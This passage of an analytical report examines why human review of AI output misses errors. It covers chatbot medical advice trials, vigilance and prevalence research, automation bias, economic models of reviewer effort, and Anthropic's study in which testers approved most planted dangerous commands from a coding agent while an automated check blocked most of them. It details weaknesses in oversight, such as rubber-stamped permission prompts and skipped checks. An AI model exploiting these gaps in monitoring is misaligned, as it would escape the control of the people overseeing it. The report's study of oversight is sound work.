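Bean and colleagues first checked whether a cheaper test could have predicted the results, using MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios, and compared each model's score on a topic with the scores of people who used that model for the matching scenario. The exam scores were higher in all 30 comparisons for identifying conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing a course of action. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were largely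 uncorrelated, though some topics had few questions (only six on tinnitus), which would weaken any correlation.

They then replaced the human participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, which received a scenario, consulted one of the three models in everyday language, and answered the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten patients chose the right course of action or none did.

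The simulations barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients using GPT-4o did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, human participants did only about 3 points better at choosing a course of action. There was no relationship for naming conditions. The researchers added these comparisons after registering their trial plan. They also tried only one simulated patient with one set of instructions, so a better simulator might have matched human results more closely.

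Other work suggests that simulators can be useful for comparing models. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. Simulators with profiles of real users, including their background and message style, produced ratings of AI assistants that had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results from customer-service tasks, comparing simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so institutions that serve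 a varied public have particular reason to be wary of them.

### Whether the results still apply

The models in the trial are old. OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4o that was tested, and a spokesperson told reporters that the company's newer models are much better at health questions. The comparison with search engines is also dated, because few search results carried AI summaries in 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether their users will do better too. The trial data give some support for this doubt. Command R+ had the lowest score on conditions when it worked alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations. The margins of error are about six points, so that order may be due to chance, but there is no sign that models with better scores when working alone had better conversations.

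Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, objects that the participants were asking about made-up illnesses, and people may behave differently when they are ill themselves. The researchers chose written scenarios to avoid putting patients at risk, and they acknowledge that the participants felt none of the stress of a real emergency. It isn't obvious which way using scenarios biases the results. Real patients have more reason to be careful and can answer questions about their own pain, but they don't have a page listing every relevant fact.

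OpenAI's other reply addresses the cause of the failures. According to company data reported by The Star, ChatGPT models in early 2026 were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version. Bean agrees that chatbots should ask such questions, as doctors do. But a chatbot has to ask the right questions before the user stops reading.

In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that began with vague messages (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*). Eight of the 12 first replies included at least three questions relevant to urgency, and nine included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One case opened with a misspelt message about vomiting and possible food poisoning. The patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection, which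 can be life-threatening, but none of the models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

A short instruction to ask first and advise later reduced premature replies from nine to none. It was less effective at getting models to ask for the missing fact. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case. The demonstration was small and used scripted or simulated patients, and the researchers picked cases that would expose the problem. It shows that models from mid-2026 could still fail in this way, but not how often they do so with real users.

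Newer models also remain less accurate when they are given less information. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 30 medical cases in two versions. One had only symptoms and history, which is usually all that someone at home has, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave the cases to six frontier models, and all of them did worse on the symptoms-only versions. GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 65.8%.

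No one seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial using models from 2026 and human users. The closest match is a Chinese trial sponsored by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration*, which enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine and could show whether the gap appears in another country with another model.

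Other studies test possible remedies. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a model designed to ask for context. In a study of 130 people, users preferred it to the model it was trained from and rated its questions as more relevant, but these results measure preference, not accuracy. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports that in a trial with 2,113 people in China, those who took a short online course before consulting a chatbot scored higher on health awareness (2.95 against 2.34).

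*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study in which doctors watched every conversation between the chatbot and a patient. They never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging for a system whose job is to ask questions, but the study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group, and received its funding from Google's parent company.

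### What this does to the forecast

In the formula u = p × m, the rate of uncaught errors cannot exceed p, the model's own error rate. A tester who gave the models in the Oxford study complete scenarios would have put p at about 5% for naming a condition. The formula would then predict an uncaught error rate of at most 5%, even if users checked nothing, but more than 65% of participants' answers were wrong.

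Part of the discrepancy is that p depends on the questions people ask. With the participants' own messages, about 31% of conversations contained no relevant condition, six times the rate with complete scenarios. The rest arose because people also got things wrong after conversations that did contain one. The miss rate covers only wrong outputs, so the formula needs another term:

share of wrong final answers = p × m + (1 − p) × r

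Here r is the share of right outputs that the person misreads or ignores. With p at 31%, r must have been at least about 50% to produce the trial's results, even if participants never corrected a bad conversation. (This counts a conversation as right if it mentioned any relevant condition, however many wrong ones came with it.)

In the housing office, r would be small because staff send the model's letter unchanged. Incomplete requests could still cause many errors. Suppose that in 10 of the 1,000 monthly requests, staff forget to include a fact that should change the letter, such as a repayment plan the tenant has already agreed. The model writes a letter that is correct for the facts it has, and a reviewer who compares the draft with the request finds nothing wrong. All 10 letters go out, along with about 4 containing ordinary mistakes, so 14 bad letters reach tenants instead of the forecast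 4. Halving the model's ordinary error rate would reduce the total only to 12, whereas it would fall to 9 if the model asked about the missing fact half the time.

This problem would not show up in the model's score on complete questions or in the reviewer's record with faulty drafts. Deployment simulation would reveal only the part that shows in a single reply, before the user has answered a question or acted on the advice. A deployment-context evaluation tests a model together with the users, reviewers, workload and incentives of a real setting. The Oxford trial is an example, though it covered only the users. The office could run a modest evaluation of this kind by having staff write fresh requests from real case files. Whoever marks the resulting letters would also need to see the files, because the requests alone would not show what staff had left out.

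## Why reviewers accept wrong output

Suppose the housing office's staff give the model every fact it needs, and it still puts the wrong rent in a letter. The tenant will receive the mistake only if the reviewer accepts the draft. Psychologists have studied three reasons people accept errors they should have caught. Attention fades when people repeat the same check many times. People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. And in automation bias, people follow a machine's wrong suggestion instead of using their own judgement.

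Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and all three processes probably contributed. A forecast of uncaught errors depends on which process is responsible, because a better model affects them differently. A better model makes errors rarer, which directly triggers the prevalence effect, but reviewers' attention would fade over a long afternoon of checking letters whichever model wrote them.

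### Fading attention

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more submarines as their watch went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, the Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published his findings in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's test, in which participants watched a pointer that moved one step around a circle every second. About once every 100 steps, the pointer skipped a step, and participants had to report it. The longest sessions lasted two hours.

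Detections fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored performance completely. A telephone message urging participants to try harder also improved performance sharply. But warning them in advance that skips would be more frequent at a certain point had no effect. This is discouraging for any office that relies on a standing instruction to check carefully.

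*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports results from three laboratories. Within two hours, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two, so the miss rate rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Under the break-even condition, a model that made half as many errors would more than offset that increase.

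Researchers still disagree about why reviewers catch fewer errors over time. Many use signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing an error. A reviewer may have low sensitivity, meaning wrong drafts look much like right ones to them, or a strict criterion, meaning they need strong evidence before they object. A stricter criterion produces more misses but fewer false alarms, whereas lower sensitivity produces more misses for the same rate of false alarms. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decline often comes from a stricter criterion, and that sensitivity falls only in very demanding tasks.

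The 2025 review casts doubt even on those falls in sensitivity. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports neither real signals nor false ones, which can look in the data like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Of the three possibilities, inattention seems the most relevant to approvals of AI output, because a person who rubber-stamps the output clicks "approve" without reading it.

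### The prevalence effect

Mackworth's participants could miss a skip by blinking, whereas a reviewer can study a letter for as long as they like. But people who search at their own pace still miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists first found this in laboratory tasks with non-experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether it also affects radiologists who screen for breast cancer.

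Over nine months, researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They added them so gradually that only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Nine months after the last mammogram was added, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where half of the scans showed cancer.

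| | About 1% of scans show cancer | 50% of scans show cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans flagged as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the later session, all six readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible.

In signal detection theory, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of cancers found, F is the share of healthy scans flagged, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the later session, which had many cancers. With only 50 cancers, that difference could be due to chance. The criterion, −½[z(H) + z(F)], is higher when readers are more reluctant to call a scan abnormal. It was −0.28 in the later session and +0.16 in the clinic, so most of the change came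 from the radiologists' greater reluctance in the clinic. Evans and colleagues point out that such reluctance is sensible in much of life, because an apparent sighting of something very rare is usually a mistake.

The study could not change prevalence without changing other conditions too. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and had no other duties. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but interruptions and workload could also have raised the miss rate there.

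Even if prevalence explains the whole difference in miss rates, the effect is far too small to make a better model worse overall. Suppose each cancer stands for an error in a model's output. When errors make up 50% of outputs and reviewers miss 12% of them, the uncaught error rate is 6%. When errors make up 1% and reviewers miss 30%, it is 0.3%. Errors became 50 times rarer while the miss rate rose by a factor of 2.5, so uncaught errors fell by a factor of 20. A manager who assumed the miss rate would stay at 12% would have forecast 0.12%, and the actual rate would be 2.5 times that. The study doesn't show what happens when a model's error rate falls from 10% to 8%, where a much smaller rise in the miss rate would cancel the gain.

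The effect may also take time to appear. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people in several experiments who had practised when signals were common kept detecting more of them later, whether signals were then common or rare. Staff who learned to check drafts from an error-prone model may likewise stay alert for a while after a better one replaces it. A test in the first weeks could then underestimate the eventual miss rate, and new recruits who have seen only good drafts might miss more errors from the start.

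### Automation bias

AI output proposes an answer, unlike the images that radar operators and radiologists search, and a wrong answer may keep the reviewer from reaching the right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this effect in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. About 70% of the doctors in each of the trial's two groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's summary.

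Half of the doctors received GPT-4o's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

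These averages understate the effect of a single wrong suggestion, because they include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, and all six cases were equally hard, the doctors chose the wrong diagnosis in about 38% of the cases with a flawed suggestion, compared with less than 10% when the advice was sound.

The trial's conclusion attributes the drop to automation bias, but it could also be the ordinary effect of bad information. Doctors would presumably also do worse after reading a misleading referral letter or laboratory report, which would not normally be called bias. The trial had no group without AI suggestions, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. It also had no group that received the same errors from a human colleague. The explanation doesn't change the hospital's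 uncaught error rate, but it does change the remedy. Training doctors to distrust AI would help with a bias. If the problem is bad information, they need a way to check the facts.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared AI with human advisers. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an adviser and then answered again. They followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, though, and the AI may have argued better. In another of the experiments, a conversation with the AI persuaded people to accept a wrong answer 42% of the time, while a one-line message stating the same answer did so 17% of the time. This suggests that reviewers are more likely to accept a wrong answer when they also read a model's fluent explanation than when they see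 the answer alone.

The same experiment, with 420 psychology students, is one of the few to test directly how a model's track record affects whether people accept its next error. The adviser, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was always the one the student had most confidently answered correctly, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The figures below give the share who switched to that wrong answer among students who had a conversation with the adviser.

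| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the students could not tell a good adviser from a bad one, and the difference between 38% and 48% may be chance. With feedback they could, which protected them from the bad adviser. But they also learned to trust the good one, so they accepted its next error about three times as often as the bad adviser's. If reviewers in an office learn that a new model is nearly always right, they could miss a larger share of its remaining errors for the same reason. The effect may differ in size there, because Jones and colleagues had instructed the adviser to be as persuasive as possible, which an office would not do with a model that reads rent tables.

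### The Claude Code permission study

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI programming agent, which writes and runs code on a user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before it takes an action, and the user approves or rejects the action. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automated check, which blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans and published a comparison of auto mode with human review to justify the change.

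A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about how they responded to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the study's software replaced the text of one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it had no consequences.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked 6 that the check had let through, so using both would have blocked 943 (89.6%), barely more than the check alone.

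Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same. This looks like fading attention, although testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. Fatigue can't explain the low rate early on. The study can't separate two other possible causes, low prevalence and automation bias. Each tester saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, and an AI agent had apparently proposed it.

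When the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, the miss rate u rose from 83% to 95%, a factor of only 1.14. Over the whole study testers missed 86.4%, so the miss rate could grow by a factor of at most 1.16. Any cut of more than about 14% in the number of dangerous commands will therefore reduce the number that get through, even if testers stop catching any. For example, if an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous commands, 864 pass at the study's overall miss rate, while a better agent that proposes 850 can get at most 850 past the testers.

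The automated check missed 11% of dangerous commands, so its miss rate has much more room to rise. If the agent proposed half as many dangerous commands but the check missed more than 22% of them, more would get through than before. That could happen if the commands that a better agent still gets wrong are also the ones that look most reasonable. An institution that replaces poor human review with a good program can expect far fewer uncaught errors, but it can no longer be sure that every large improvement in the model will reduce them further.

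The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of the catch rate for a careful engineer on a live system. The testers used an environment that the vendor had set up, so a destructive command could not harm anything they cared about. People protecting their own code would probably look harder, although they would not have an evaluator watching them. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual review works badly, and a comparison that uses only dangerous commands favours a strict check, since a program that blocked everything would score 100%. These limitations are unlikely to account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

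### Approvals in ordinary use

Anthropic also published records from real users, who approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and if only 3% of commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. It may even be reasonable to skim prompts when so few of them matter.

The contrast with plans is more revealing. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so the same people, using the same product, evidently do read and object to some of what it proposes. A plan is a natural point to stop and think, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work already under way. But users may reject an error-free plan because they prefer a different approach, so 39% is not a catch rate, and the two figures do not measure the same kind of review.

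By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had reduced the number of prompts they saw by writing a rule that approves certain commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Manual approval has a miss rate of 100% in those sessions, and no experiment on how people respond to prompts would reveal this.

Anthropic's last comparison measured harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained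 an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real work, but it is weaker in other ways. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved commands manually may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged many harmless auto-mode sessions, the share with serious harm would look low even if auto mode caused as much damage overall as manual approval. The result is consistent with the experiment but would not be convincing on its own.

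### Reviewers who check and still miss the error

Inattention does not explain every reviewer's mistakes, though it is a natural explanation when someone approves a dangerous command in a second or two. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had explained in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions.

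The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, a miss rate of 61%. In most of the cases they missed, they were confident that the code met every requirement, with 34 of 43 ratings at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. And they had nearly always done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the compulsory tests, but the extra effort often went to the wrong place:

- In 23 cases the check was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to look over its own work.
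- In 5 cases the programmer tested a sensible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5 cases the programmer produced output that exposed the defect and did not recognise what it meant.
- In 4 cases the programmer recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

One task asked for a function that totals a customer's charges. The agent's version ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To find such an error, a reviewer has to guess how the code might be wrong, which is hard when the code looks plausible.

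Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference to the fix rate. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but part of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. The defects also varied in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% to 75%, so the 61% is specific to these defects.

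Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful. In two other tasks, the agent's code failed the supplied tests and a comment explained the problem. Programmers fixed hidden defects about as often before seeing such a failure (39%) as afterwards (40%). The order of tasks seemed to matter, however. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the pattern is real, a better model would weaken review in one more way, because visible failures would be rarer and reviewers would see longer runs of correct work between them.

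## Whether checking is still worth a reviewer's effort

Suppose the housing office has a reviewer who never tires, doesn't overtrust machines and knows exactly how often the model is wrong. Even this reviewer will check less carefully as the model improves, because each minute of checking finds fewer mistakes. In the simplest economic model of this choice, uncaught errors first rise as the AI gets better and then fall. The rise depends on assumptions that won't hold everywhere. So far, experiments have shown a drop in reviewers' effort more clearly than a rise in uncaught errors.

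### A simple model of effort

Let e be the effort the reviewer puts into each letter, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete check. Effort e catches a share e of the errors, so the miss rate is 1 − e. It costs the reviewer ke²/2, where k is larger when checking is more tiresome, and the square means that each extra bit of care costs more than the last. The reviewer earns R for every letter that goes out correct. The expected payoff per letter is then

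R(1 − p(1 − e)) − ke²/2

A little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate Rp and the cost at the rate ke. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, which gives

e = Rp/k

or full effort if Rp/k is more than 1. Below full effort, the uncaught error rate is

u = p(1 − e) = p − (R/k)p²

If R/k = 5, the reviewer values a correct letter ten times as much as the effort of a complete check. When 20% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer checks everything and u is 0%. When 10% are wrong, the reviewer catches only half the errors and u is 5%. At an error rate of 5%, u is 3.75%. At 1%, the reviewer catches one error in twenty and u is 0.95%. Halving the model's error rate from 20% to 10% therefore raises the office's bad letters from none to 50 in every 1,000.

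The peak is at p = k/(2R), here 10%, where the reviewer catches half the errors. Below that error rate, further improvement always helps, because the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the miss rate grows.

The reviewer is better off at every step, because the effort saved is worth more than the rewards lost. But the move from 20% to 10% leaves the office worse off if it values a correct letter more than 1.5 times as highly as the reviewer does, even after counting the reviewer's saved effort as a gain. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict in a richer model, in which workers can also do the task by hand. Access to AI can't make the institution worse off in that model if worker and institution value outcomes alike. But when the institution has more at stake, a more capable AI can hurt it, because workers who are poor at checking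 switch from doing the job themselves to passing on the AI's output unread.

### Which assumptions produce the hump

The reviewer's reward in this model depends only on results, so the return on checking shrinks in proportion to p. This alone makes the miss rate rise when the AI model improves. For uncaught errors to rise too, reviewers must also have been catching nearly all errors when errors were common, and whether they were depends on how much effort it takes to find the last few.

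In Lijo's search model, the last few errors take a long time to catch. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, each halving of the miss rate adds about 3.5 minutes of checking. Suppose an error takes ten minutes to repair when caught and causes a loss of 600 minutes if it gets out. As long as the AI's error rate is above 0.85%, the best policy leaves an uncaught error in 0.85% of drafts. Below that rate, the best policy is not to check at all. Reducing the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% therefore cuts checking from about 12 minutes per draft to less than one, but the customer sees no change in quality.

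A third possibility is that reviewers either check everything or don't bother. If a complete check takes 27 minutes, finds every error and saves 600 minutes each time it does, it pays only when the error rate is above 4.5%. The three models give these uncaught error rates:

| Model's error rate | Effort model, R/k = 5 | Lijo's search model | Complete check or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.85% | 0% |
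| 10% | 5% | 0.85% | 0% |
| 5% | 3.75% | 0.85% | 0% |
| 4% | 3.2% | 0.85% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.85% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0.49% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With a rational reviewer, the number of uncaught errors may rise gently and then fall, stay flat or jump suddenly as errors become rarer. An office would need to know how its staff search to predict which will happen. In all three models, the miss rate rises towards 100% as errors become rare, so a manager who uses the old miss rate will forecast too few uncaught errors.

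Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their model, a better AI always improves the joint performance of worker and AI if the worker judges the AI accurately. Only workers who overrate the AI can do worse with a better one. This is compatible with the hump because Qi and Wang count successful projects, and their workers use the effort they save to take on more projects, so the number of successes can rise even when a larger share of projects fails.

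### The contracting paradox

The office could respond by raising R. Suppose k is £1, so that a complete check takes effort the reviewer values at £0.50. To keep the reviewer catching half the errors, R must equal £0.50 divided by the error rate p, which is £5 per correct letter at an error rate of 10%, £50 at 1% and £500 at 0.1%. As the error rate falls, the checking also becomes less valuable to the office because it finds fewer errors.

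Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, a firm may sensibly respond by delaying a better AI, by dropping human review and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps staff alert. The firm would do better with an AI that makes errors in predictable places, because reviewers could concentrate on those.

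Yin and colleagues formalized the paradox in two theorems. The first covers linear rules, such as a fixed payment per correct output. To sustain a given level of effort from a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the level of effort. The second covers every rule in which pay rises with the number of correct outputs and depends on nothing else about the work. These rules include random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons with other reviewers. For the same kind of reviewer, expected pay must be at least C log(1/p), with a different constant. As p falls, this minimum grows much more slowly than 1/p, but still without limit.

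The second theorem is limited because its proof requires one rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can pay less by rewarding long runs of letters without an uncaught error. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus of about £824 for each such run of 1,000 letters would induce the same effort as £500 per correct letter, at an average cost of 50p a letter. However, someone would have to recheck all 1,000 letters to know whether the reviewer had earned the bonus.

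Yin and colleagues also assume that pay can't be negative. If the office could fine the reviewer £500 for every uncaught error, it would get the same effort, and the fines would average 25p a letter. Few clerks would accept such a contract, but professional liability works similarly.

### Bonuses for planted errors

Their own remedy is to pay for catching planted errors. The office puts a known mistake into a share ρ of the drafts and pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. With the costs of the simple model and a reviewer indifferent to risk, the best effort becomes

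e = ρb/k

The formula no longer includes the error rate p. The reviewer can't tell a planted mistake from a real one without checking, so they take the same care over every letter, and the reward for that care depends on how many mistakes the office plants. With k at £1, if the office planted errors in 5% of drafts and paid £10 for each catch, the reviewer would again find half the errors. The bonuses would average 25p a letter, plus the cost of preparing the mistakes, whether the model was wrong in 10% of drafts or 0.1%.

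If the miss rate depends only on effort, this scheme makes the separability assumption true by design. The office's uncaught error rate would then be 5% at an error rate of 10%, 0.5% at 1% and 0.05% at 0.1%, as the usual calculation predicts.

Planting errors fails if reviewers can recognise the planted ones at a glance, since they would then have no reason to read anything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that staff caught in the past, or altering the AI's output to resemble its natural errors. Partial recognition does less damage. In the simple model, effort falls by a fifth if reviewers think an ordinary draft is only 80% as likely to contain a planted error as it was at the outset.

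In simulations of opinion-poll labelling, combining the bonus scheme with a better choice of items to label cut the cost of reaching a given precision by about 80%. But the simulated workers behaved as the model assumes, so this doesn't show how real workers would respond. The theory also treats planted and real errors as equally hard to find. Staff who earn bonuses for spotting last year's mistakes may get good at finding those but still miss new kinds.

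### Recruiters who knew how good their AI was

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides evidence that people save effort when an AI looks reliable. Participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. A field experiment with recruiters found both patterns too.

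Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts from a model in which a recruiter either relies on an AI's signal about a candidate or spends a fixed amount of effort to find out the truth. If the signal is worthless, the recruiter always investigates and is always right. If it is perfect, the recruiter is right without investigating. At intermediate quality, the recruiter sometimes trusts a wrong signal, so accuracy follows a U-shaped curve as the AI improves. Accuracy is lowest at the peak of the hump in uncaught errors. Dell'Acqua argues that the curve is J-shaped if investigation helps but doesn't guarantee the right answer, with the best AI giving better results than the worst.

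To test the idea, he hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a job that needed mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters received either no AI advice or advice from one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. They worked alone on the first four résumés and practised with their AI on the next eight, learning the correct answer each time, and only the last 32 counted. Each recruiter earned their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

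The figures below add his estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI. They leave out 19 people who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
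| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker of the two realistic AIs spent about 11 seconds more on each résumé than those with the better one, a large and statistically clear difference, although they didn't click on significantly more information. Their advantage in accuracy is much less certain. They made correct decisions one percentage point more often, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On the scale that also counts confidence, they scored 0.21 points higher, at the edge of significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance. The accuracy advantage appeared mainly among experienced recruiters.

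A bigger problem with the idea that the recruiters stopped paying attention is that they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. The AI was right 85% of the time and the recruiters only 74%, so on balance their own interventions made the decisions worse.

Recruiters could make two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting correct ones, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of each. Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI must have accepted about half of its wrong recommendations, or about 7% of all their decisions. Those using the 75% accurate AI accepted hardly any of its wrong recommendations, about 1% of all decisions. But they also rejected about 31% of its correct recommendations, compared with 22% for the better AI, which offset most of the gain from catching more errors. These estimates are uncertain because the AIs' accuracy figures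 are rounded, and catching nearly all the weaker AI's errors seems remarkably good for people who were right 72% of the time without help. If the estimates are even roughly right, though, recruiters missed more of the better AI's errors, and the effect hardly shows in overall accuracy.

Recruiters without AI spent ten seconds less per résumé than those with the 75% AI, which also fits the theory badly. They should have worked hardest, since they had no AI advice to rely on. Recruiters may need time to weigh doubtful advice, or such advice may make them more interested in the task.

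Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their AI was, and they could observe its accuracy in the practice round. This makes the experiment a fair test of the effort model, which assumes that reviewers know p. In most offices nobody announces the error rate, so staff may take months to adjust their effort to a new AI model, and may adjust it too much.

### An AI reviewer that knew the odds

Lijo tested the search model in October 2026 on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs drafted by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief contained nine figures from company accounts, and Lijo put one wrong figure into a chosen share of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Its instructions gave the drafter's error rate and counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each uncaught error as 600 minutes. Looking up all nine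 lines therefore saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5%.

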